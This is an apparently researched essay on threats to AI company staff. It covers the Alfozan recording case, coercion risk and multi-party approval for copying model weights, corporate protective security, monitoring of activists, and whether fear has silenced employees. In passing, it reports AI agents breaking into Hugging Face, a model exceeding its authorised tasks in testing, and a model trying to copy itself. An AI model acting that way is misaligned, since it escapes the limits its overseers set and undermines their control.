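Alfozan's lawyers say he has no "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. Curiosity could explain why someone built a recorder, but it less convincingly explains why he would make and keep recordings and transcripts of dozens of meetings, if prosecutors can prove he did.

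Alfozan's travel plans are harder to interpret, because he might have been visiting family, moving home or running away. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and his wife and baby left the country two days before on tickets from a Saudi military official. The defence says the official is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. Alfozan was about to start parental leave and had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November.

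Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused him bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay it and to withhold travel documents, but the judge thought that losing $1 million might not deter someone with access to so much money.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month another judge, Vince Chhabria, expressed concern about keeping him in custody unless the government disclosed evidence of a more serious crime. Prosecutors then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

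On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. So prosecutors had become more confident about trade secrets within about a week, but they announced no similar change on espionage.

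The next day, the government asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

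In an earlier case of alleged state direction, federal prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees in 2019 with spying for Saudi Arabia. It was the first time they had publicly accused the kingdom of running agents in the United States, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019).

One of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reported that he had taken bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials. The officials wanted to identify critics of the kingdom. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and prosecutors cited his departure when arguing against bail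 for Alfozan.

In the Twitter case, prosecutors said what Saudi officials had received, why they wanted it and how they had paid for it. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged any of this about Alfozan's recordings. The Twitter case makes it more plausible that Saudi officials would try to recruit someone inside OpenAI, but it is not evidence that they recruited Alfozan.

Abouammo was paid rather than threatened, so his case is also a poor guide to how employees behave when someone they love is in danger. Banks have more experience with employees in that situation.

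### When robbers hold the family

In December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast and held their relatives hostage. The officials went to work the next day, as the gang had ordered, and that evening helped the gang steal about £26.5 million. The British and Irish governments blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement.

The two men had spent a whole day among colleagues without raising the alarm. An employee in this position may look like an accomplice. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part in the robbery, but they offered no evidence at his trial, and a court acquitted him in 2008. Staff who expect their employer or the police to treat them as suspects have less reason to ask for help.

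The bank replaced its own banknotes with new designs after the robbery, which made much of the stolen money hard to spend. An AI company has no similar way to make stolen weights hard to use, so it can only release better models and wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

Cryptocurrency holders are a closer comparison, because one person with the right password can often transfer a fortune within minutes, usually irreversibly. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his partner. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder before police freed the couple. That May, masked men in Paris tried and failed to abduct the daughter and grandson of the head of another French cryptocurrency company.

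Balland's kidnappers demanded the money from a colleague, so a kidnapping victim does not need to control it himself. An AI company can, and probably should, remove its chief executive's access to the weights, but someone who kidnapped him could still pressure whoever has access.

Weights are less useful than cash to ordinary criminals, who would have to find a buyer or pay for the expensive computers that run a large model. The bank and cryptocurrency cases therefore show that coercion can work, but not that it is likely at an AI company. A state could run the model itself, but kidnapping an American engineer would risk a diplomatic crisis, and the state might well get what it wanted by hacking or bribery.

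### The arithmetic of multi-party authorisation

Suppose any one of five people can alone approve copying the weights out of a company's secure systems, and each has a 5% chance of being coerced in a given year. (The 5% is invented and probably much too high.) If each person's risk is independent of the others', the chance that an attacker coerces at least one of them and gets the approval he needs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

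If the company requires two approvals, coercing exactly one person no longer helps the attacker. The chance of that is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.4%, and subtracting it leaves a 2.3% chance that at least two people are coerced. If the company requires three approvals, coercing exactly two people doesn't help either. The chance of that is 10 × 0.05² × 0.95³, or 2.1%, and subtracting it as well leaves a 0.12% chance that at least three are coerced.

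The gang in the Northern Bank robbery coerced both officials together, which shows why it is dangerous to assume that the risks to each keyholder are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker coerces all five keyholders at once, and each keyholder's total risk is still 5%.

| Approvals needed | Chance of success if risks are independent | Chance of success with a 1% risk of coercing all five together |
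|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| Two | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Three | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Four | 0.003% | 1.0% |

The chance in the first row falls because more of the danger now comes from a single event that affects everyone. In the third row, the chance is about nine times higher than before. Requiring a fourth approval hardly helps, because no number of approvals can bring the chance below 1%.

The rule would still be worth having, because holding several people at once takes more accomplices and creates more chances for something to go wrong, so weaker attackers may not try. A company can also make a joint attack harder by choosing keyholders who live in different places and keeping their names secret. A compulsory delay before copying begins would help, since kidnappers would have to hold their victims for longer without anyone noticing.

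Careless colleagues are a more ordinary weakness. If people approve requests without reading them, an attacker needs to coerce only one employee, who can then ask for the second approval in the normal way. If the rule requires two approvals and a coerced employee can get a colleague's approval half the time by asking, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2.3% to 12.4%, assuming the risks are independent. That removes about half of the rule's benefit.

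How much the approval rule slows the company depends on how easily it can reach its keyholders. If each of the five is available within an hour 80% of the time, the company can get one approval within an hour almost always, three approvals 94% of the time, and all five only 33% of the time. At night, when perhaps half of them would answer, it could get three approvals 50% of the time. Engineers who often need to move weights would find this frustrating and might look for ways around the rule.

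A delay is tolerable when someone wants to copy the weights, but could be disastrous when someone needs to shut down a dangerous model. **The company should therefore require several people to release the weights, but only one to stop a model.** A coerced employee could then stop a model, which would cost money, but her colleagues could restart it.

Multi-party authorisation does little to protect know-how. A researcher can describe what she remembers without a colleague's approval, and whoever recorded OpenAI's meetings needed no approval either. Telling fewer people about each secret would protect it better but would hinder research.

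### Vetting foreign staff

Alfozan's arrest gives companies a reason to look more closely at foreign employees, and doing so is partly justified. A government can put more pressure on someone whose parents live under its control than on someone whose whole family lives in California. A company would be irresponsible to ignore this when deciding who should have access to weights that a hostile state wants.

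However, nationality is a poor way to identify the few people under pressure. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people from countries it worries about, and foreign governments are pressing two of them for secrets. A screening process that detects 80% of such cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 52 people, only one or two of them under pressure. The other 50 might lose their access or their jobs because of where they were born.

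Screening only foreigners would also miss some of the people it was meant to find. Abouammo was an American citizen, and the Northern Bank robbers did not need foreign employees because they could reach the officials' families at home.

American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security. Even lawful suspicion can drive away talented people. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but several of its prosecutions of academics collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics complained that it had made researchers of Chinese descent afraid to work in the United States. An AI company that frightened its foreign researchers might lose some of them to a rival, or to the countries it was worried about.

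It would be better to base checks on access, by checking every employee who can reach the weights or the most sensitive research. The company could ask them all about debts, outside offers and relatives who might be in danger, and repeat the questions every year because their circumstances may change. It could also watch for unusual behaviour, such as repeated searches about meetings unrelated to a person's job. Such searches can be innocent, so the company would need to talk to the employee before making any accusation.

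How a company treats foreign staff also affects whether they report threats. An engineer whose brother has just had a visit from the secret police could be the company's best source of warning, but she will probably keep quiet if she expects to lose her access as soon as she mentions it.

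## How protecting staff changes a company

AI companies have responded to threats much as other large companies do, by hiring people to guard staff and watch for danger. This costs very little compared with training a model. Protection is likely to affect a company more by changing who it watches, which colleagues can talk freely to each other, and whose advice its leaders hear.

### What companies do and what they spend

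During the lockdown of November 2025, OpenAI advised employees to take off their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with its logo. On 11 April 2026, the day after the attack on Altman's home, the company was advertising four corporate security jobs, according to Mother Jones (2026). They included a risk analyst and security leaders for San Francisco, Washington and the data centres. OpenAI had probably decided to hire before the attack, since few companies could plan and advertise four jobs in a day.

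Entrepreneur reports that Anthropic says it runs round-the-clock security. Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a fast-growing department that handles bodyguards, investigations, travel, events and crises. Its advertisement for a *Security Development Project Specialist* shows that the same department plans the security of new offices.

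The best figures on protection spending come from companies that don't build frontier models. Palantir's spending rose 150% in 2025 to nearly $3 million, which implies about $1.2 million the year before. Oracle's rose 85% to $5.6 million, which implies about $3 million before the rise, and most of the money protected its co-founder Larry Ellison. Entrepreneur reports that the share of S&P 500 technology companies disclosing spending on executive protection grew from 26.8% in 2021 to 38.1% in 2025, but it doesn't say who did the count.

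These figures depend on what companies have to disclose. Publicly traded American companies must report the benefits they give top executives. Regulators count guards at an executive's home or on private trips as a benefit, but generally not guards at the office, so the published totals may leave out much of a company's security spending. A company that spends $50,000 also counts the same toward the 38.1% as one that spends $5 million, and that figure could rise simply because companies follow the disclosure rules more carefully.

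OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held during the surge of threats in spring 2026, so they did not have to publish what they spent on protecting their top executives, and neither is known to have done so. They also do not disclose how many guards they employ, which is sensible, or how they divide security spending between executives and other staff. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, but the disclosure rule covers only Alphabet's own top executives, so its disclosures would not show the cost of protecting DeepMind's researchers.

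Ordinary staff almost certainly get much less protection than executives, because personal protection is too expensive to give to everyone. The Conference Board, a business research group, and the analytics firm ESGauge found that the top 10% of spenders pay an average of $1.2 million a year for full-time protection teams, armoured vehicles and intelligence about threats. Spending that much on each of 3,000 employees would cost a company $3.6 billion a year. Most employees get a guarded office, some advice, and a security team that looks for threats against them.

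### From a worrying message to a decision

Threat assessment begins with a report, such as a receptionist's description of a strange visitor or an email forwarded by an employee. Anthropic has advertised for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* to assess "persons of concern" by established methods. A reposted version of the advertisement adds monitoring social media and hidden web forums to the analyst's duties.

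AI companies also have a source of reports that most companies lack, because people tell chatbots things they might not say to anyone else. On 14 August 2026 a man told Anthropic's model, Claude, that he had just bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights, according to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*, a French news report. (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the case in 2025.)

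An assessor then judges how close the person is to violence, usually giving more weight to behaviour than to words. She asks whether the person has a worsening grievance, has become fixated on someone, or has tried to get a weapon or approach the target. She also considers what might hold him back, such as a job, a family or medical treatment. Buying a rifle would matter a great deal in a case like this one, but someone would first have to check whether he had bought it.

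The next decision is whether to contact the person, ask someone close to him to help, or tell the police. Anthropic went to the San Francisco police five days after the man's message. The company told officers that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", Common Dreams reports, but its employee declined to show them the full messages, citing company policy. The police did not arrest him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

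The policy may protect users' privacy, and police can still ask a court for a warrant to read someone's messages. But in this case it left officers with an alarming summary and no way to check it. If Anthropic believed the man was about to kill people, it should have shown officers the messages that led it to think so, and if not, it should have given them a less alarming summary.

The last step is to recheck serious cases, because someone who seemed harmless may become a threat later, for example after losing a job. Assessors should also close cases, because otherwise the list of suspects can only grow.

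The case for all this work rests largely on Secret Service research, including the finding that nearly everyone who attacked federal targets had earlier behaved in concerning ways. An older Secret Service study, which Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published in 1999, applies more closely to a famous executive. It covered 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or approached them with a weapon, and fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police of their intentions. A company that investigated only explicit threats would therefore miss most of the people it should worry about.

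However, these studies covered only people who had attacked someone or come close to doing so. Many people have grievances, buy guns or become obsessed with a celebrity, and hardly any of them attack anyone. Because attacks are so rare, even a very good assessor will mostly raise false alarms.

Suppose a company receives reports about 2,000 people in a year, and two of them would attack if nobody intervened. (Two is an invented number, and far higher than the record since 2025 suggests.) An assessor rates 90% of the real attackers as dangerous, and 5% of everyone else. She will rate about 102 people as dangerous, about 100 of whom would not have attacked.

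A company that sent all 102 names to the police would be wrong about 98% of them. A second, more careful inquiry would shorten the list. If it again catches 90% of the attackers and clears 90% of the harmless people, about 12 names remain, and roughly one in seven is a real attacker. This assumes that the second inquiry doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Since most of the people flagged are harmless, a company has good reason to start with mild measures, such as a phone call, and to keep severe ones for people who still seem dangerous after a closer look.

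After an attack, companies are tempted to lower the threshold for flagging someone. Suppose the assessor now catches 95% of attackers but also flags 10% of harmless people. She will wrongly flag about 100 more people every year and catch one more attacker every ten years. That might still be worthwhile if being flagged leads to a phone call, but it is much harder to justify if it brings armed officers to someone's door.

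Companies also have reason to fear failing to report a dangerous user. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over activity that its staff had flagged, but did not tell the police, according to another article in Mother Jones (2026). Eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them children at a school. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might not have prevented the killings, but the Canadian authorities were angry that the company had not made one.

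Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies face significant liability if they fail to report a user who then commits a crime. He expected that as the companies "become more hated", they would report too many people, even knowing that some should not be police targets. Liability makes this likely because a company may pay heavily for failing to report a murderer, while a false report mostly harms the person reported.

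Anthropic reported a threat to its own chief executive, whereas OpenAI did not report a danger to strangers. Two cases at different companies can't establish that AI companies take threats to their own people more seriously than threats to strangers. But a company could guard against such a bias by using the same threshold for reporting both, and by having someone outside the executive's protection team decide whether to report.

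### The reported monitoring of activists

The September 2026 reports that Anthropic was building a system to track anti-AI activists originated in one article in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) relied on job advertisements, the company's statements to *The Wall Street Journal*, and a podcast on which two Anthropic security managers had appeared the year before.

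On the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's trip to a large city. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about emerging risks, warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that the organisers of a protest had changed its starting time, and Anthropic changed the executive's route to avoid the protest. Nothing in Ellison's quoted remarks indicates that the protest was about AI, and a company might want the same kind of warning about a marathon or a burst water main. The trip also happened well before the surge of threats in 2026, so the surge can't have prompted this monitoring.

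The word "predictive" has a better basis, since a security manager said on the podcast that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". But this is a goal stated in the ordinary language of threat assessment, which always tries to predict violence. It is weak evidence that Anthropic has software for forecasting what activists will do.

The job advertisements are more troubling. One, for an enterprise intelligence specialist, lists activism alongside terrorism and crime among the threats to "identify, assess, track, and investigate". The specialist would research specific "threats, actors, and events" using public sources. The advertisement for the specialist's likely manager has a similar list, but says that a separate Protective Intelligence team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. That suggests the specialist would follow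 activism as a general trend, though "actors" could easily include named campaigners.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw before he published. It then rejected the article's headline and framing, according to the Italian news report *Anthropic nella bufera*, from TecnoAndroid. The company said it was not building a predictive system to surveil activists and had never claimed to be, and described the work as ordinary physical security for its employees. It did not dispute the wording of the advertisement, but said activism was only one of many categories of risk that a security team watches.

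On this evidence, Anthropic has a corporate security department that monitors protests and keeps files on people it considers dangerous. The evidence does not show a purpose-built system for tracking activists. In its denial, Anthropic does not say whether it records the names of peaceful campaigners, how long it keeps those records or who else can see them, which are the questions that matter most to those campaigners.

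The civil-liberties objection is partly that organising a protest is lawful, and someone who learns that a company lists it next to terrorism may stay at home. The First Amendment restricts the government rather than companies, so Anthropic may generally read public posts about a protest. The objection is much stronger when a company passes names to the police, who can question or arrest people. The advertisement for the analyst who assesses "persons of concern" also mentions sharing information with police and other companies, so one company's mistaken suspicion about someone could spread to others.

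Security staff may also protect a company's reputation, not only its people. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* advertisement describes the department's purpose as protecting "people, assets, operations, and reputation". A critic who publishes an accurate but embarrassing report can harm a company's reputation without endangering anybody. If analysts treat protecting reputation as part of their job, they have a reason to monitor such critics.

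The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Boguslaw also warns that this would give AI companies more government intelligence and influence over whom federal agencies regard as a threat. His prediction is reasonable, because agencies would depend on the companies to tell them about much of the danger.

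Companies have a reason to watch activist forums. An analyst reading PauseAI's forum might have noticed the message from Moreno-Gama that someone flagged as ambiguous. But opening a file on everyone with similar fears would mostly collect the names of peaceful people.

Activists are often better placed than a company to notice that someone in their group is becoming dangerous, because they know him and can ask what he meant. They are less likely to call Anthropic if they think it is spying on them. A company could keep more of their trust by recording when and where protests will happen but not who attends, and by opening a file on a person only when his behaviour points towards violence. It could also publish these rules without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

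### What changes inside the company

Tighter security affects employees every day, though most will never receive a threat. The simplest change is stricter control of visitors. A company with good reason to worry about strangers may require invitations and escorts, which also discourages academics and friends at other companies from dropping in. Researchers then hear fewer opinions from people the company doesn't pay.

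Separating teams disrupts work more. A team of 40 people contains 780 pairs of colleagues who might discuss their work. If the company divides the team into four groups of ten and forbids discussion between groups, only 180 pairs remain, 77% fewer. An engineer may then spend a week on a problem that someone in another group has already solved. But a spy or extortionist who reaches one employee learns about only a quarter of the work.

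In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could discuss some unreleased models. The newspaper linked the tighter rules to fear of foreign spying, so they are not an effect of violence. It will often be hard to tell why a company has become more closed, because security measures such as locked doors protect against both spies and gunmen.

A dispute with security guards can also disrupt a company directly. In September 2026 guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses authorised a strike over stalled pay talks. Anthropic responded by emailing all staff that it was best to work from home, Boguslaw reports. The president of the guards' union complained of pay of $22 an hour, or about $46,000 a year for full-time work. Anthropic was offering its new threat intelligence lead at least $220,000. Underpaying guards may cost a company more than it saves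 if its offices can't stay open without them.

Security managers are likely to gain influence as the danger grows. Anthropic says its threat intelligence lead will brief senior executives and "directly shape decisions about where and how we operate, travel, convene, and grow", which are business decisions as well as safety ones. A security manager who approves a public meeting can be blamed if someone is hurt, but if the company cancels the meeting on her advice, nobody will find out whether it would have been safe. She therefore has a reason to be too cautious, and executives need someone else to argue for going ahead.

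Leaders may also become more distant from their critics, because an executive whose staff steer him round every protest never has to hear the protesters. The technology journalist Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic's use of Samdesk as a way for executives to avoid the public. This is a little unfair, since an executive can't easily tell a peaceful crowd from a dangerous one. He can also still read what his critics write, though that is easier to put off than a conversation with an angry person.

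Fear can also change how leaders interpret criticism. Hours after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago", and that he had underestimated the power of words. He seems to have meant *The New Yorker*'s investigation. *Mother Jones* called the suggested link to the attack unsubstantiated, and no public evidence has since shown that the article influenced Moreno-Gama. Altman's reaction is understandable so soon after an attack, but if a company came to treat critical journalism as a physical danger, it would lose one of the ways its leaders learn about their own mistakes.

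Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". If he is right, protection that looks like spying or hiding could increase the hostility it is meant to guard against. Secret files on campaigners are much more likely to do this than guards at the door, which are unlikely to increase hostility because most people understand why a threatened company would want them.

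### Do bodyguards protect model weights?

A bodyguard protects a company's model weights only if the person he guards could be forced to help someone reach them. A chief executive shouldn't have access to the weights, and the engineers who do are less famous and probably have no bodyguards. Guarding the chief executive therefore does little to protect the weights directly, although it makes it harder for a kidnapper to use the executive to pressure colleagues.

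Other kinds of protection overlap more. A guard who stops an intruder protects both the staff and the computers in the building. Anthropic has advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* to protect people, data and infrastructure through technical analysis and sensitive interviews. An employee who reports that a stranger has threatened her brother may need this investigator's help. Anthropic's advertisement for a geopolitical intelligence analyst also covers both threats from foreign states to its staff and threats to its intellectual property. Combining the work makes sense, because a state that wants the model weights may begin by approaching an employee.

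The two kinds of security don't compete much for money. Oracle's $5.6 million would pay for about 15 engineers at the $385,000 salary Alfozan earned at OpenAI, not counting shares. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford both. They don't compete much for staff either, because bodyguards and security engineers have different skills.

More plausibly, protecting staff competes with other security work for executives' attention. A petrol bomb at the chief executive's house is frightening and easy to understand, while a weakness in the controls on the model weights is abstract, and fixing it may delay the next model. Leaders who have just approved a large increase in protection for staff may feel that they have dealt with security. But an attack might also make them take all security more seriously, including measures that slow engineers down.

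No good evidence shows which of these happens more often. OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security in August 2026 shows that a company can suddenly give technical security more attention, but it came just after two technical security failures. To find out, one would need to know how much each company spent on protecting people and on protecting weights before and after April 2026, how many staff did each kind of work, and whether independent testers found the weights harder to steal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published this information. They could give an outside auditor the annual totals and a summary of the test results without revealing publicly how they guard any particular person or building.

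## Effects on disclosure and on what staff say in public

Employees can make themselves a little safer by staying out of the news, which, unlike hiring bodyguards, costs nothing. If threats change AI companies mainly by frightening individuals, as the history of abortion clinics suggests, one of the first changes should be in what staff are willing to say in public. AI companies have made their staff harder to recognise in the street, but their researchers have not stopped warning about AI. Where there is evidence that staff are afraid to speak, they mostly seem to fear their employer.

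### Visibility, candour and technical disclosure

Threats could make staff less visible and less candid about risk, and could lead companies to publish less technical information. Visibility is how easily a stranger can learn who works for a company and what they do there, for example from interviews or a paper's author list. Candour is how frankly staff and leaders describe what might go wrong. Technical disclosure is more formal and includes system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and test results that developers publish when they release it, and reports on incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

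A company can make its staff less visible without making anyone less safe. An outside scientist who wants to check a test for dangerous abilities needs the method, the results and someone who will answer questions, but not a photograph of the engineer who ran it. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported that Anthropic has almost entirely banned staff from using items with its logo. Such a ban doesn't reduce what people can learn about Anthropic's models.

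However, some candid disclosures depend on people being willing to speak publicly. *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman drew on conversations with more than 100 people, but The Decoder pointed out that many of its most critical details came from Altman himself. Readers might never have learned them if he had stopped giving interviews. A warning is also more convincing from a named person, because others can check what that person was in a position to know and what they stand to gain.

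Technical disclosure can suffer too. Researchers win jobs and promotions partly through papers with their names on them, so if a company removes the names, an engineer has less reason to spend two months writing up a failed safety test. Cautious editing is harder to detect, because readers don't see the draft. An author who fears attention may replace "the model tried to copy itself" with "the model behaved unexpectedly in some conditions".

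A company can avoid part of this loss by letting staff be candid in private. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, following similar steps by Anthropic. With a good policy, an engineer can report a danger without becoming publicly known. But the public may hear nothing about the danger, and she will only use the policy if she trusts the company not to punish her.

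### What staff have said since the attack on Altman's home

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hostility to AI had led executives at large and small technology companies to reconsider how they talk about their products. This is the most direct evidence that fear has affected what executives say, but they could be saying less or saying the same things more cheerfully. A week after the April attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already called for more emphasis on AI's benefits (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). An executive who took this advice might become less candid about AI's dangers while appearing in public as often as before.

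Altman usually kept his family private, but within hours of the attack he published a photograph of his husband and their child, hoping that it "might dissuade the next person", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

There is little testimony from ordinary staff. According to World Journal, the father of an Anthropic employee told the *New York Post* that his son and his son's colleagues hardly discuss their work after hours. He had also warned his son to be careful because he could easily become a target. The account comes from one anonymous parent, and the same report lists spying first among the dangers, so fear of spies could explain the staff's silence as well as fear of violence could.

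Public warnings have continued since the attack. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left their jobs in February, two months before the attack. If the attack had frightened researchers into silence, there should have been fewer such departures afterwards, but one of the most widely read departure announcements came in September.

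Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning had 142 million views on X within about two days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. (Many people probably saw it more than once, so Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) was too generous in turning views into 100 million people.)

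According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held OpenAI shares. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not personally seen it compromise on safety. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere and willing to speak, but not that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

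The reply of a colleague who stayed is better evidence of whether staff are afraid to speak, because he still had a job at the company to lose, while someone who is leaving no longer needs its approval. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Axios reported that he put the chance of AI killing humanity in the next decade at over 10%. He spoke under his own name, although staff at the company had received several threats that year.

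Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reported that in November Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with staff worries about unreleased models. People who talk to reporters anonymously might do so because of threats, but employees who reveal internal arguments have always had good reason to withhold their names.

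This doesn't rule out that threats silenced some people, because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer gave researchers much more to warn about. Suppose 30 researchers were willing to speak out before the summer, and 90 would have been willing afterwards without the threats. If threats silenced a third of those 90, 60 would still speak, twice as many as before, and an observer who counted only warnings would miss the 30 who stayed silent.

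The companies have also kept publishing embarrassing technical information. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. According to CoinGape, Anthropic published a report in October on cases in which its model Claude had exceeded its authorised tasks during testing. Anthropic even disclosed some of its spending on protection. Its filing to sell shares to the public listed $2.7 million for the personal security of employees, including Dario Amodei, according to World Journal.

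It is harder to tell whether threats have made the technical reports less complete. Comparing system cards from before and after April 2026 would help. If the later cards named fewer authors but described as many tests and failures, the companies would have made their staff less visible without disclosing less about their models.

### Fear of the employer

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

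Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the company's statements about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers had just lost their jobs, which gave them a reason to describe the company harshly, and the passages Engadget quotes don't identify any frightened colleague. OpenAI denied punishing the researchers for raising concerns and said it agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping up an open dialogue with outside researchers.

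The firings could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the fired employees did wrong can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so they may avoid all of them. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules about what staff may discuss and with whom.

Fear for their reputation also keeps AI workers from raising safety concerns in meetings, according to a study described by Mousicos (2026) in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. Fear of violent strangers is very unlikely to explain this, because strangers would not hear what someone said in an internal meeting. Coxon similarly said that executives soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" but admit their fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

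Most of the known evidence that AI staff stay silent therefore has little to do with violence. Asking staff only whether they are afraid to speak in public would not isolate the effect of threats, because the answers would combine people who fear an attack with people who fear dismissal. A company would need to help these two groups in quite different ways.

### Who got the blame for the April attack

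Altman partly withdrew his suggestion that a critical article had put him in danger. An editor from Transformer, a newsletter about AI, objected to his implication that journalism was responsible for the attack, and Altman replied that he regretted some of his words, according to The Spokesman-Review. He called "incendiary" a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", The Decoder reported. It is unclear whether he changed his mind about the article's effect or only about the word. His original post had also said that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Fortune (2026).

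Others blamed those who warn about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney prosecuting Moreno-Gama, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not single out one side.

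Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised people who promise a life of leisure as well as doomers, and Angelo presents Lehane's remarks partly as advice to the industry, so it is a little unfair to treat them only as an attack on campaigners. But he spoke after a firebombing, and listeners were bound to connect "consequences" with the people whose fears the suspect shared.

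Some of OpenAI's staff objected. According to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, one of them, Wolfe, agreed that a few bad actors may have encouraged the violence, but thought it harmful to "lump all AI critics together" as doomers and suggest they shouldn't express their concerns. He wanted OpenAI to earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight.

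PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that its own work makes violence less likely. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the group exists to give worried people "a peaceful, democratic path". This is plausible for many of its members, but Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's forum for about two years before the attack. A peaceful alternative may not be enough to stop someone who is determined or ill.

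### Do warnings of extinction cause violence?

The case for blaming the warnings rests mainly on Moreno-Gama, whose alleged document repeats them. A reader who believes that a few executives are about to destroy humanity might conclude that killing them is justified. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told the newspaper that people can misread arguments about such high stakes in this way. He did not think it was appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but wanted it to work to prevent radicalisation.

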